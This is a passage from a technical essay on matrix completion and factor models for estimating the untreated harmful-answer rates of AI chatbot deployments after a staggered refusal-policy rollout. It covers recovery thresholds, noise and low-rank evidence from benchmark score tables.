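The coherence of the deployments runs from 1, when the patterns are spread evenly over the deployments, to $n/r$, when some pattern belongs to a single deployment. The coherence of the weeks is defined the same way, with rows in place of columns. A table is incoherent if both coherences are small.

In the jailbreak example, ten deployments had a loading of 2 and forty had a loading of 1, which gives a coherence across deployments of 2.5. The coherence would be 5 if the jailbreak affected only those ten deployments, all equally, and 50 if it affected only one.

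The theorems also need a condition on single cells. If every nonzero singular value is set to 1 and the layers are added up, the largest entry of the resulting table must not be too many times its root-mean-square entry. This rules out tables where several patterns all peak in the same cell.

Neither condition restricts the singular values, so even a weak pattern can be recovered if there is no noise. Candès and Recht prove that low-rank tables with randomly oriented patterns are nearly always incoherent, and in that sense "most" low-rank tables qualify. But a company's products aren't chosen at random, and a single deployment with a pattern of its own is enough to make the coherence high, however many ordinary deployments there are.

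### How many random cells are enough

Candès and Recht proved that nuclear norm minimisation recovers an incoherent table exactly, with high probability, from about

$$C\,n^{1.2}\,r\log n$$

randomly chosen cells, where $C$ is a constant they don't specify. This holds for ranks up to roughly $n^{0.2}$, and a version with $n^{1.25}$ covers higher ranks. For a large table it is a tiny share of all the cells. It also means that a practical computation usually gives the same answer as a search for the lowest-rank table, which is infeasible.

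This bound is weak because the number of cells it requires per unknown grows with a power of $n$. Candès and Tao replaced the power with logarithms, giving a bound of $C\,n\,r\log^6 n$ cells, but they had to assume "strong incoherence", which also limits how similar two deployments' loadings can be. Regional versions of the same chatbot would have nearly identical loadings, but at low rank this has little effect on the bound.

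Candès and Tao also showed that no method can succeed with fewer than about $n\,r\log n$ random cells. The logarithm comes from the coupon collector's problem, in which someone who draws coupons at random needs many more draws than there are coupons to get one of each. Here the sample must include at least one cell from every row and column, because an unseen row has unknown loadings. The rank matters because a row's information may be in only a few of its cells. If the table consists of five separate 10-by-10 blocks with zeros elsewhere, the sample must include at least one of the ten cells in each row that lie inside a block.

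In *Matrix Completion from a Few Entries*, Keshavan, Montanari and Oh (2009) showed that a different algorithm can recover tables of bounded rank from on the order of $n\log n$ cells. Their result requires the singular values to be of similar size. In the running example, the deployments' levels produce a singular value of about 500 and the jailbreak produces one of about 26, so this requirement matters unless the levels are handled separately.

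Recht (2009), in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion*, removed most of these extra assumptions and gave an explicit constant. For a square table, his condition is

$$m \;\ge\; 64\,\max(\mu_1^2,\mu_0)\;r\,n\,\beta\log^2(2n)$$

where $m$ is the number of observed cells, $\mu_0$ bounds the two coherences, $\mu_1$ bounds the largest single entry as described above, and $\beta$ is any number above 1. A larger $\beta$ makes failure less likely. The bound is within a constant and one logarithm of the lowest number that any method could need.

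Because the constant is explicit, the developer can calculate how many observed cells its own table would need. At rank 5, with both $\mu$'s at their minimum of 1, the condition requires more than 339,000, but the table has only 2,500 cells. At that rank, the bound exceeds the total number of cells unless the table has at least about 41,000 rows and as many columns, so it guarantees nothing for any panel of AI deployments that a developer is likely to have.

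The other bounds have the same problem. If the unstated constants in the two earlier results were equal, the $\log^6 n$ bound would improve on the $n^{1.2}$ bound only for tables with more than about $10^{52}$ rows. These theorems describe how the requirement grows as tables get larger and are not a practical guide to a table with 50 rows.

### Phase transitions in experiments

Simulations give much more encouraging results. Candès and Recht generated random low-rank tables, hid random cells, and tried to recover them by minimising the nuclear norm. They repeated this 50 times for each combination of table size, rank and number of observed cells, and counted a recovery as successful if its relative error was below 0.1%. The results for 40-by-40 and 50-by-50 tables were very similar, which they took as a sign that their theoretical conditions may be too conservative.

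Later experiments found a phase transition, a sharp boundary between conditions where recovery almost always succeeds and conditions where it fails. Wei, Cai and colleagues (2016), in *Guarantees of Riemannian Optimization for Low Rank Matrix Completion*, tested 800 by 800 tables with 10% to 95% of the cells observed. Their algorithms take the rank $r$ as given. Tables of that rank form a curved surface in the space of all tables. Each step moves along the surface's tangent to reduce the error on the observed cells, then returns to the surface by keeping only the $r$ largest singular values.

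These algorithms recovered the table reliably until the number of unknowns passed about 90% of the number of observed cells, or about 1.1 observed cells per unknown. If the same ratio held for a 50-by-50 table, 528 randomly chosen cells would be enough to recover it at rank 5, and 2,400 would be enough at ranks up to 31.

There are three reasons to discount this result. The simulated tables are products of random Gaussian numbers, so their coherence is low. The algorithm is also given the true rank, which a developer would have to guess. Finally, Wei and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if the relative error over the whole table was below 1%, which allows larger errors in the missing cells. Suppose every cell in the developer's table is near 10 harmful answers per 1,000 conversations. If the 2,400 observed cells were exactly right, a 1% error over the whole table could mean an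 error of 0.5 in each of the 100 missing cells, which is half the policy's true effect of 1 in the jailbreak example.

Recovery can also work when the observed cells are chosen by a fixed rule. Burnwal and Vidyasagar (2020), in *Deterministic Completion of Rectangular Matrices Using Asymmetric Ramanujan Graphs*, used a rule that spreads the cells very evenly, with the same number $d$ in every row and column. Nuclear norm minimisation then appeared to succeed whenever $d$ was at least three times the rank. Raising the rank by one or two past a critical value took the success rate from 100% to 0%.

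### Gaussian measurements

The most precise results on phase transitions are for a different problem, in which each measurement is a weighted sum of all the cells in the table, with random weights from a Gaussian distribution. *The Phase Transition of Matrix Recovery from Gaussian Measurements* (Donoho, Gavish and Montanari, 2013) reports that 2,600 such measurements were almost always enough to recover 60-by-60 tables of rank 20, and 2,400 almost never were. For 50-by-50 tables of rank 5, the boundary between failure and success was at 875 measurements, or 35% of the number of cells.

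They also found a formula for the boundary, which comes from the different problem of removing noise from a table. In that problem, an analyst sees every cell with noise and reduces the noise by shrinking the singular values, as in step 3 of Soft-Impute. *Minimax Risk of Matrix Denoising by Singular Value Thresholding* (Donoho and Gavish, 2014) proved a formula for the largest average squared error that can remain when the analyst chooses the best threshold. For square tables whose rank is a tenth of their size, the formula gives 0.351 as a fraction of the noise variance, and the measured boundary for 50-by-50 tables was 0.350. Donoho and colleagues found the same agreement in experiments across many ranks and shapes.

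The figure of 875 is a count of Gaussian measurements, not the number of cells a developer needs to observe. Donoho and colleagues state that they did not study matrix completion and that its boundary is different. A Gaussian measurement is a weighted sum of every cell, so it detects the nonzero cell even in the table that has only one. Candès and Recht tested both approaches and found that recovery succeeded over a far larger range with Gaussian measurements than with observed cells. A developer can't take Gaussian measurements, because each one would include all 2,500 untreated outcomes, and nobody can observe 100 of them.

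### What noise does to the boundary

These thresholds are all for exact recovery, which is impossible when the observed cells contain noise. Kabashima, Krzakala and colleagues (2016) analyzed the noisy case in *Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization*. Their setting is Bayes-optimal, meaning that the analyst knows the distributions that produced the loadings, factors and noise and uses them optimally, so no method can have a lower average squared error.

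Kabashima and colleagues found that, without noise, there is a sharp transition to perfect recovery when the number of observed cells equals the total number of loadings and factor values. With noise, the error changed smoothly with the share of cells observed, even when the noise variance was only 1% of the variance of the true cells. The analysis is for very large tables whose rank grows in proportion to their size. They call their results conjectures because the analysis relies on methods from statistical physics that are not rigorous.

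In a noisy panel, failure therefore depends on how large the error is compared with the effect the developer wants to detect. The estimate doesn't suddenly become right at some number of observed cells. Wei and colleagues saw the same behaviour in simulations, where the error grew in proportion to the noise and shrank as they added observed cells.

The count of unknowns helps to put a size on this error. Donoho and Gavish proved that for large, square, fully observed tables, no method can guarantee an average squared error below

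$$\frac{r(2n-r)}{n^2}\times\text{noise variance}$$

The fraction is the number of unknowns divided by the number of cells, which is 19% in the running example at rank 5, compared with 35% for shrinking the singular values. With 2,000 conversations per cell, the noise variance is about 5. Shrinkage then guarantees a typical error of about 1.3 harmful answers per 1,000 in a single cell, and no method could guarantee less than about 1.0. Averaging over the 100 treated cells would reduce the error, but probably by less than the factor of ten that independent errors would give, because an error in one deployment's loading affects all ten of its missing weeks.

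Noise can also make the observed cells useless for finding a pattern. In the analysis by Kabashima and colleagues, an analyst with a square table learns nothing about the missing cells if the observed share is below $(1+D)\,r/n$, where $D$ is the noise variance divided by the variance of the true cells. Removing the levels and weekly shifts leaves a jailbreak pattern with a variance of about 0.26 per cell, so $D$ is about 19. If five equally strong factors made up that variance, the formula would require 200% of the cells. With 20,000 conversations per cell, $D$ falls to about 1.9 and the requirement to 29%. The developer would therefore benefit from more conversations per cell, but not from observing more cells of the same quality.

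### Why the thresholds don't carry over to a rollout

If 4% of the cells in the running example were missing at random, each deployment would be missing about two of its 50 weeks, and each week about two of its 50 deployments. In the actual rollout, forty deployments are missing nothing and ten are missing all of the last ten weeks. The probability that random deletion would remove all ten of those weeks from a given deployment is about 1 in $10^{14}$. The theorems guarantee recovery for nearly all random sets of observed cells, but the exceptions may include every set that a rollout could produce.

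The trouble arises even though every row and column has enough data. Each adopting deployment still has 40 observed weeks, and each of the last ten weeks has 40 control deployments. Both counts are well above the 15 that would satisfy Burnwal and Vidyasagar's rule of thumb at rank 5, but that rule assumes the observed cells are spread evenly, and here they are not.

Suppose a new jailbreak appears in week 41 and works only on the ten consumer chatbots that have just adopted the refusal policy. It adds 3 harmful answers per 1,000 to each of them in each of the last ten weeks. This pattern has rank 1, and its coherence is 5 for both deployments and weeks. If the missing cells were scattered at random, the developer would see about 96 of the 100 affected cells and could easily fill in the rest. In the rollout, all 100 are missing, so the estimated untreated outcomes are 3 per 1,000 too low,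 and the developer concludes that its policy is less effective than it is, or even harmful. The rank, the coherence and the number of observed cells (2,400) are the same in both cases, so the cases can't be distinguished by a threshold based on those three numbers alone. For a missing block, the threshold must also depend on the block's height and width.

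## Recovery when the missing outcomes form a block

A panel with two deployments and three weeks is enough to show how a missing block interferes with recovery. Each entry is the number of harmful answers per 1,000 conversations, and the treated deployment adopts the refusal policy just before week 3.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control deployment | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Treated deployment | 3 | 6 | $x$ (missing) |

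The treated deployment's rate in week 3 was 5 with the policy in force. The developer needs $x$, the rate it would have had that week without the policy.

### Three estimates of one missing outcome

If one factor accounts for the whole table, the treated deployment's rate is always the same multiple of the control's. The multiple is 3/2 in week 1 and 6/4 in week 2, so $x = 1.5 \times 6 = 9$ and the effect of the policy is $5 - 9 = -4$.

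Minimising the plain nuclear norm gives another answer. A table with two rows has at most two nonzero singular values, and

$$(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)^2=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

The two squares add up to the sum of the squared entries, which is $101+x^2$. The product $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ is the square root of the determinant of $\mathbf{L}\mathbf{L}^\top$:

$$56\,(45+x^2)-(30+6x)^2=20\,(x-9)^2$$

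For any $x$ below 9, the squared nuclear norm is therefore

$$\|\mathbf{L}\|_*^2=101+x^2+2\sqrt{20}\,(9-x)$$

Its slope, $2x-2\sqrt{20}$, is zero at $x=\sqrt{20}\approx 4.47$, where the nuclear norm is 12.7, compared with 13.5 at $x=9$. The estimated effect is $5-4.47$, or about $+0.5$, so a policy that prevented four harmful answers per 1,000 would appear to increase them slightly.

Unpenalised levels and weekly shifts bring the estimate up. Let $g_t$ be the gap between the treated and the control deployment in week $t$, which is 1, then 2, then $x-6$. The levels and shifts absorb everything except the variation of this gap around its mean $\bar g$, and what remains has the nuclear norm

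$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_t (g_t-\bar g)^2}$$

This is smallest when the third gap is 1.5, the average of the first two. The missing outcome is then 7.5 and the effect is $-2.5$, the same as in difference-in-differences. With only two deployments, every value of the penalty $\lambda$ gives this answer.

| Method | Untreated outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rank one | 9 | −4 |
| Plain nuclear norm | 4.47 | +0.5 |
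| Nuclear norm with levels and shifts | 7.5 | −2.5 |

All three answers agree perfectly with the five recorded untreated outcomes, so the developer can't choose between them by looking at the fit.

The figure of $\sqrt{20}$ is the size of the block of control outcomes before the rollout, which are 2 and 4. A block's size here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In a rank-one table, the plain nuclear norm fills in the missing block correctly if that block is no larger than the block of control outcomes before the rollout. If it is larger, the method shrinks it to that size. The missing block in this example has a size of 9, so the method shrinks it to a size of $\sqrt{20}$.

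The same thing can happen in the running example of 50 deployments over 50 weeks. Suppose the only pattern in the table is a jailbreak whose circulation is 1 for forty weeks and rises to 3 in the last ten, just after the ten most exposed deployments adopt the policy. Those ten have a loading of 2, and the controls have a loading of 1. The missing outcomes are then all 6, so the missing block has a size of 60, while the 1,600 control outcomes before the rollout are all 1 and have a size of 40. The method fills in 4 instead of 6, so a policy that prevents two harmful answers per 1,000 would appear to have no effect. Adding levels and shifts doesn't help, because they fit every observed cell on their own and also give 4.

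### The threshold for larger tables

For tables with many factors, Capponi and Stojnic (2023), in *Causal Inference (C-inf)*, worked out exactly where the nuclear norm stops recovering a missing block. Their table has $n$ rows, $n$ columns and rank $k$, and $b=k/n$ is the rank as a share of the largest possible rank. The untreated share $h$ is both the share of deployments that are controls and the share of weeks before the rollout. As $n$ grows with $b$ and $h$ fixed, recovery in what they call the typical worst case holds if and only if

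$$b\;\le\;\tfrac12-\sqrt{h(1-h)}$$

As in the classical theorems for scattered cells, the observed cells contain no noise and the estimate must match them exactly. "Typical" means that the patterns across deployments and across weeks are random, with every orientation equally likely. "Worst case" means that the two sets of patterns may be related in the least favourable way, which is when they are identical lists of numbers. Below the threshold, the probability of exact recovery approaches one. Above it, the error can be arbitrarily large for some tables, because multiplying every entry by ten also multiplies the error by ten.

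The proof starts from the fact that any candidate table must match the true one in every observed cell, so the two can differ only inside the missing block. Changing the block can shrink patterns already in the table, which lowers the nuclear norm, but it usually also creates new patterns, which raises it. The true table has the smallest nuclear norm if the increase is always larger than the decrease.

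Capponi and Stojnic turn this comparison into a condition on how much of each pattern lies in the missing rows and columns. Take a single factor, and let $s$ be the treated deployments' share of the sum of squared loadings. Let $s'$ be the share of the squared factor values that falls in the weeks after the rollout. The nuclear norm then recovers the table if

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{s'}{1-s'}\;\le\;1$$

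In the small panel, the treated deployment has 9/13 of the squared loadings and week 3 has 9/14 of the squared factor values. The ratios of these shares to the remaining shares are 9/4 and 9/5. Their product is $\frac94\times\frac95\approx 4$, so recovery fails.

With several factors, each ratio becomes a matrix, and the condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the product of the two matrices is at most one. This condition covers mixtures of patterns as well as individual patterns, because factors can be mixed without changing the table. In the worst case, the two matrices are equal, and the condition requires that no mixture of the patterns have more than half of its squared size in the treated rows.

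A single random pattern would have about 20% of its squared size in 10 of 50 deployments. But with five patterns to mix, some mixture will be much more concentrated than that. To find the most concentrated one, Capponi and Stojnic use free probability, a theory that gives the eigenvalues of sums and products of large random matrices. The share of this mixture that lies outside the treated rows is

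$$x=c-\sqrt{c^2-(h-b)^2},\qquad c=b+h-2bh$$

Solving the condition $x\ge\frac12$ for $b$ gives the threshold. The values $h=0.8$ and $b=0.1$ give $x=\frac12$, so the running example at rank 5 is exactly at the threshold.

The formula is valid only for $h$ above one half. It doesn't change if $h$ and $1-h$ swap places, so it appears to allow rank 5 even when just 10 deployments are controls and just 10 weeks come before the rollout. In that case $x$ is actually 0.02, and some mixture has 98% of its squared size in the treated rows. The error comes from squaring both sides of

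$$\sqrt{c^2-(h-b)^2}\;\le\;c-\tfrac12$$

which is legitimate only if the right-hand side is not negative. The right-hand side equals $\frac12(1-2b)(2h-1)$, so for $b$ below one half it is negative whenever $h$ is below one half. The original condition then fails at every such rank.

### How the size of the rollout matters

The worst case requires the pattern across 50 deployments to be the same list of numbers as the pattern across 50 weeks, and there is no reason to expect this in a panel of chatbots. In a companion paper with the same main title, Capponi and Stojnic (2023) assume instead that the two sets of patterns are independent. The limit on the rank then exactly doubles:

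$$b\;\le\;1-2\sqrt{h(1-h)}$$

Independence helps because the mixture most concentrated in the treated deployments is no longer paired with the one most concentrated in the treated weeks. Capponi and Stojnic consider independence the most reasonable assumption when there is no reason to favour one structure over another.

For a panel of 50 deployments and 50 weeks, the two formulas give these limits:

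| Untreated share $h$ | Treated deployments × weeks | Missing cells | Highest rank, worst case | Highest rank, independent patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 × 25 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 20 × 20 | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 15 × 15 | 9% | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 × 10 | 4% | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 5 × 5 | 1% | 10 | 20 |

The limits are low given how few cells are missing. The experiments of Wei and colleagues suggest that if 4% of the cells were missing at random, recovery could work up to about rank 31. At $h=0.5$, no rank that grows in proportion to $n$ is recoverable, and even a single random pattern has only an even chance of recovery. Athey and colleagues hid a block of the same shape in their tests on stock returns, and matrix completion still had the lowest error when the table was roughly square. This is compatible with the low limits, because a method can have the lowest error without recovering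 the table exactly.

The limits are tighter than they look, partly because the theorem covers the plain nuclear norm. The deployments' levels and the weekly shifts therefore use up two of the five ranks in the running example. The theorem's condition also doesn't depend on the singular values, so a factor that moves the rates by 0.1 harmful answers per 1,000 counts towards the rank as much as one that moves them by 10.

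Capponi and Stojnic tested both thresholds by simulation, using 80-by-80 tables and $h$ between 0.6 and 0.95. In both cases, the boundary between success and failure fell close to the predicted curve. They set all the nonzero singular values to one, which is known to produce hard cases, and randomly chosen singular values gave equal or better results. A table of 80 rows is close to the size a developer might have, so the reliance on very large $n$ is probably not a serious weakness.

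The assumption of random orientation is a bigger concern. A developer picks its most exposed products for the policy, possibly because it expects a jailbreak to spread. The surge example has rank one, far below the limit of 5, but recovery still fails because the pattern is concentrated in the treated deployments and the last ten weeks.

*Estimation of Linear Functionals in Multilayer Panels under Staggered Adoption* (2026) gives a guarantee that relies on low coherence instead. For a table of rank $r$ and coherence $\mu$, it is sufficient that the share of rows with missing entries is at most

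$$\frac{1}{2\mu r+1}$$

At rank 5 and the lowest possible coherence of 1, this allows one deployment in eleven to be treated, or four out of 50. With the jailbreak example's coherence of 2.5, it allows only one of the 50. The running example has ten treated deployments, so it has no guarantee of this kind.

The same paper describes how Choi and Yuan (2026) get around this without new data by dividing the missing cells into small groups and solving a separate problem for each, so that every problem has few missing cells. The developer could likewise fill in one treated deployment at a time, using a table of that deployment and the 40 controls. At rank 5, a single row among 41 has an average share of $5/41$, or 12%, even for the most concentrated mixture, so its ratio $s/(1-s)$ is about 0.14. The ratio for the weeks is about 1, so the product is also about 0.14, far below the limit of one.

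### Tables that are only approximately low rank

Real panels have a few strong patterns and many weak ones, so exact recovery is unrealistic. *Exact Error in Matrix Completion* (Capponi and Stojnic, 2024) calculates how large the error becomes when the table has $k$ large singular values and all the others are at most $\sigma_\varepsilon$. The observed cells are still free of noise.

Below the worst-case threshold, the size of the error over the missing block is at most

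$$\sigma_\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{1}{(1-s_i)^2}}$$

with one term for each treated row. The $s_i$ are the shares of the strong patterns that lie in the treated rows, and they are zero for any rows left over. Some tables reach this bound. At the threshold the largest share is one half, so no term exceeds 4 and the error is still limited. Beyond the threshold there is no limit at all.

The result is easier to use as a ratio. If all the weak singular values are equal, divide the typical error in a missing cell by the typical size of the weak patterns in a cell (both as root mean squares). An estimator that got the strong patterns exactly right and ignored the weak ones would have a ratio of about 1 if the weak patterns were spread evenly over the table. Capponi and Stojnic compared their formula with simulations on 40-by-40 tables with $h=0.9$, so that 16 cells were missing:

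| Rank share $b$ | Formula, worst case | Simulation, worst case | Simulation, independent patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 3.46 | 2.33 |
| 0.10 | 3.76 | 3.82 | 2.66 |
| 0.15 | 4.16 | 4.24 | 3.18 |
| 0.20 | 4.62 | 5.00 | 3.73 |

The formula is accurate except at $b=0.20$, which is exactly on the threshold. The worst-case ratio is high partly because the weak patterns happen to be concentrated in the missing block. This matters much less with independent patterns, but the errors are still two to four times the size of the weak patterns.

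For the running example at rank 5, the worst-case formula gives a ratio of about 2.7. If small quirks of individual products typically add or subtract 0.5 harmful answers per 1,000, the error in a missing cell could be about 1.4 per 1,000, which is more than the true effect of 1 in the original jailbreak example. Averaging over 100 cells would reduce the error only to the extent that the cells' errors have different signs.

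Oddly, the error is largest when the strong patterns are much stronger than the weak ones. At $b=0.15$, when all the singular values were equal, the error was 3.43 times the size of the weak patterns. When the strong ones were six times as large as the weak ones, it rose to 4.01 times. The limit is 4.16, so a developer whose panel has a few dominant patterns should expect an error close to the worst case.

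Capponi and Stojnic distinguish weak patterns from noise. They argue that the cigarette sales data depart from low rank because states really differ, not because of recording errors. A panel of chatbots would have both weak patterns and noise, but the error formula covers only the weak patterns. Capponi and Stojnic warn that replacing one kind of departure with the other can lead to wrong conclusions in calculations this precise.

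### Filling the block from the other three

When the nuclear norm fails, the data may still determine the missing outcomes. Sort the table so that the treated deployments are at the bottom, and split the untreated outcomes into four blocks:

$$\mathbf{L}=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{A}&\mathbf{B}\\ \mathbf{C}&\mathbf{D}\end{pmatrix}$$

$\mathbf{A}$ contains the controls before the rollout and $\mathbf{B}$ the controls after it. $\mathbf{C}$ contains the treated deployments before the rollout, and $\mathbf{D}$ is the missing block. If $\mathbf{A}$ has the same rank as the whole table, then

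$$\mathbf{D}=\mathbf{C}\mathbf{A}^{+}\mathbf{B}$$

where $\mathbf{A}^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which plays the role of $1/\mathbf{A}$ for tables that have no ordinary inverse.

The identity follows in two steps. Because $\mathbf{A}$ already has the full rank, every treated row of the table is a weighted sum of control rows. The weights that turn $\mathbf{A}$ into $\mathbf{C}$ are $\mathbf{C}\mathbf{A}^{+}$, and applying them to the controls' later outcomes gives $\mathbf{D}$. (There may be several sets of weights that turn $\mathbf{A}$ into $\mathbf{C}$, but they all give the same $\mathbf{D}$.) In the small panel, $\mathbf{A}=(2,4)$, $\mathbf{C}=(3,6)$ and $\mathbf{B}=6$, so

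$$\mathbf{C}\mathbf{A}^{+}\mathbf{B}=\frac{3\times2+6\times4}{2^2+4^2}\times6=1.5\times6=9$$

Grouping the product as $(\mathbf{C}\mathbf{A}^{+})\mathbf{B}$ gives a regression on the control deployments, and grouping it as $\mathbf{C}(\mathbf{A}^{+}\mathbf{B})$ gives a regression on past outcomes. Both groupings give the same product, so the two regressions, in the plain form that Arkhangelsky and Imbens describe, make identical predictions.

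Without noise, the identity can recover a table of rank $r$ from only $r$ controls and $r$ earlier weeks, provided their block has rank $r$. At rank 5, the developer could compute all 100 missing outcomes from 125 observed cells: 25 in $\mathbf{A}$, 50 in $\mathbf{B}$ and 50 in $\mathbf{C}$. With all 40 controls and 40 earlier weeks, the identity works up to rank 40, and counting unknowns gives the same limit. Minimizing the nuclear norm in the same rollout is reliable only up to rank 5 or 10, depending on how the patterns are related. Between those ranks and 40, it fails because it favors small entries, even though the observed cells determine the missing outcomes.

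If $\mathbf{A}$ has a lower rank than the whole table, no method can recover the missing outcomes with certainty. Suppose one jailbreak has only ever worked on the ten adopting deployments. Their early outcomes in $\mathbf{C}$ show how strongly each responds to it, but no control outcome shows whether it was still circulating after week 40. Adding more controls that don't respond to it wouldn't help. A factor that appears only after the rollout causes the same problem. It is impossible to test for such gaps in the small panel, because its $\mathbf{A}$ is a single row. The answer of 9 depends on assuming rank one, since any value of $x$ is possible at rank two.

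For staggered rollouts, *Uniqueness of Low Rank Matrix Completion and Schur Complement* (2022) proves that whether a completion of the given rank is unique depends only on the blocks at the corners of the staircase. Suppose five deployments adopt the policy after week 30 and five after week 40. One corner block covers the 40 controls over the first 40 weeks. The other covers the same controls and the five late adopters over the first 30 weeks. For a rank-5 completion, the developer would want both blocks to have rank 5.

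*Probabilistic Causal Panel Analysis* (2026) points out that shrinkage from a fixed penalty can leave an error even when there is enough data and the low-rank model is correct. Collecting more weeks of data won't necessarily remove this error unless the penalty weakens as the panel grows.

### What noise does to the inversion

The identity is exact for the untreated outcomes without noise, but the developer only has recorded rates. Inverting $\mathbf{A}$ divides by its singular values, so any noise that lines up with a small singular value grows. Take two controls and one treated deployment:

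| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Control 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Treated deployment | 10 | 10.5 | missing |

The treated deployment is halfway between the controls in both earlier weeks, so its weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the missing outcome is 10. Suppose that, by chance, the developer records 11.5 in week 2 instead of 10.5. The weights that reproduce the treated deployment's two outcomes are then −0.5 and 1.5, and the estimate becomes $-0.5\times8+1.5\times12=14$. An error of 1 in one cell causes an error of 4 in the estimate. With 2,000 conversations per cell, an error of 1 is less than half a standard deviation of the sampling error.

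The jump occurs because the two controls were almost identical before the rollout, so the singular values of $\mathbf{A}$ are 20.5 and 0.49. The smaller value reflects a difference of 1 in a single week, and the calculation relies on that difference to predict a gap of 4 in week 3.

One remedy is to drop the weak layer of $\mathbf{A}$ before inverting. The estimate is then 10.0 if the recorded value is 10.5, and 10.5 if the recorded value is 11.5, so the same error of 1 now moves the estimate by only half a point. But this helps only if the 11.5 was due to chance. If it was genuine, the true missing outcome is 14, and dropping the weak layer makes the estimate 3.5 too low. To decide which layers to keep, the developer needs to know how noisy the cells are, and can estimate this well from the number of conversations behind each rate.

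Using the identity without dropping anything would be a poor choice in the running example, because noise gives the recorded $\mathbf{A}$ a rank of 40 even if only five factors are real. The calculation would fit 40 weights for each treated deployment to match its 40 earlier weeks exactly, including the chance variation, and then apply those weights to the controls' noisy later outcomes.

### Estimators built on the identity

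*Structured Matrix Completion with Applications to Genomic Data Integration* (Cai, Cai and Zhang, 2016) adapts the identity to tables that are only approximately low rank. The method uses the observed blocks to find the strong patterns, and inverts only the part of $\mathbf{A}$ that corresponds to those patterns. It does not minimize the nuclear norm, so the Capponi–Stojnic threshold does not apply to it.

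Bai and Ng (2019), in *Matrix Completion, Counterfactuals, and Factor Analysis of Missing Data*, build a similar estimator from two rounds of principal components, a standard way to extract the strongest patterns from a complete table. In the running example, the steps are:

1. Extract the factors for all 50 weeks from the 40 controls, along with the controls' loadings.
2. Extract the loadings of all 50 deployments from the first 40 weeks.
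3. Convert the second set of loadings to match the first. The two analyses may mix the factors differently, but the 40 controls have loadings in both, and comparing them gives the conversion.
4. Multiply the treated deployments' converted loadings by the factors for weeks 41 to 50.

Bai and Ng put periods in rows, so they call the controls' complete records the "tall" block. *Flexible Matrix Estimation with Side Information* (2026) puts deployments (or other units) in rows and calls the same block "wide", so the two names are swapped between the papers.

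The estimator needs no penalty or repeated filling-in. It does not assume that cells are missing at random, and it allows the noise to be weakly correlated across deployments and weeks. But it requires strong factors, meaning that each one affects so much of the panel that its contribution keeps growing as the panel grows. The factors must be strong in all four blocks, including the missing one. A jailbreak that affects only two of the 40 controls would be a weak factor in the controls' block, so the first step might not detect it.

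Both the number of controls and the number of earlier weeks also have to grow for the estimates to approach the truth. The error for the missing cells shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the smaller number. A developer with 40 of each would need about 160 of each to halve the error, but 160 weeks is more than three years, and few chatbots stay comparable for that long. Recording daily rates would give more periods, but each would have fewer conversations and therefore more noise.

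*Bias-robust causal inference for panel data* adds a correction to this kind of estimate. The method fits a fixed number of factors to the untreated cells by least squares and fills in the rest of the table. It then computes the model's errors in the untreated cells, where predictions can be compared with recorded outcomes. If a treated deployment's loading is slightly wrong, the error will tend to appear in that deployment's earlier weeks too. The method subtracts a weighted average of these errors from the estimated effect, with weights chosen to cancel as much of the error in the missing cells as possible.

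At some developers, several teams may each record outcomes for overlapping sets of deployments. *Multi-source Learning via Completion of Block-wise Overlapping Noisy Matrices* (2021) introduces BONMI, a method for noisy tables of this type, and proves that its error is close to the lowest possible. Each source has to cover a share of the table's rows on the order of $\sqrt{\log N/N}$, where $N$ is the number of rows. For 50 deployments, that is about 28%, or 14 deployments per team, if the unstated constant is one.

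## Whether outcomes across AI systems have low rank

A developer can fill in a missing block only if a few factors account for most of the untreated outcomes and all of those factors appear in both the control deployments and the earlier weeks. Nobody appears to have checked this on a table of AI deployments by weeks. The closest evidence comes from tables of AI models by tests, which have approximately low rank, more clearly for capability tests than for safety tests.

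### Capability scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores of 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and web search. The scores come from developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 model-benchmark pairs (23.3%) have a published score.

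To find the rank, they hid some of the known scores and predicted them with a version of Soft-Impute that keeps a fixed number of layers. The error was smallest with two layers and grew with more. This result could have come from copying scores between near-identical sibling models, so they also held out the 17 newest models and predicted the remaining third of each one's scores from the other two thirds and the older models. Two layers still did best on the logit scale described below. On the raw scale, one, two and three layers did about equally well.

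They also looked at smaller tables with no gaps, after subtracting each benchmark's average score:

| Benchmarks | Models | Variance explained by one factor | By two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These tables are so small that two factors would explain roughly 60% of the variation even in pure noise. The real shares are well above that, but complete tables exist only for popular models and benchmarks, which may be more alike than the rest. "Rank 2" also leaves out the benchmarks' averages, which would add one to the rank as defined for a panel.

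The predictor that Zeng and Papailiopoulos built, BenchPress, works with the logit of each percentage score $s$:

$$\log\frac{s}{100-s}$$

The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100, where scores bunch together. A rise from 50 to 55 adds 0.20 to the logit, and a rise from 90 to 95 adds 0.75. The choice of scale would matter even more for harmful-answer rates, because they are close to zero. If an attack doubled the rate everywhere, a deployment at 2 harmful answers per 1,000 would gain 2 and a deployment at 10 would gain 10, so parallel trends would fail. On the logit scale both would gain about 0.7, and the weekly shifts could absorb the whole change. But the logit of zero is infinite, and a deployment with a true rate of 1 per 1,000 and 2,000 conversations a week would record no harmful answers in about one week out of seven. BenchPress moves such scores slightly away from the endpoint,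 and with rates this low the estimate could depend on how far it moves them.

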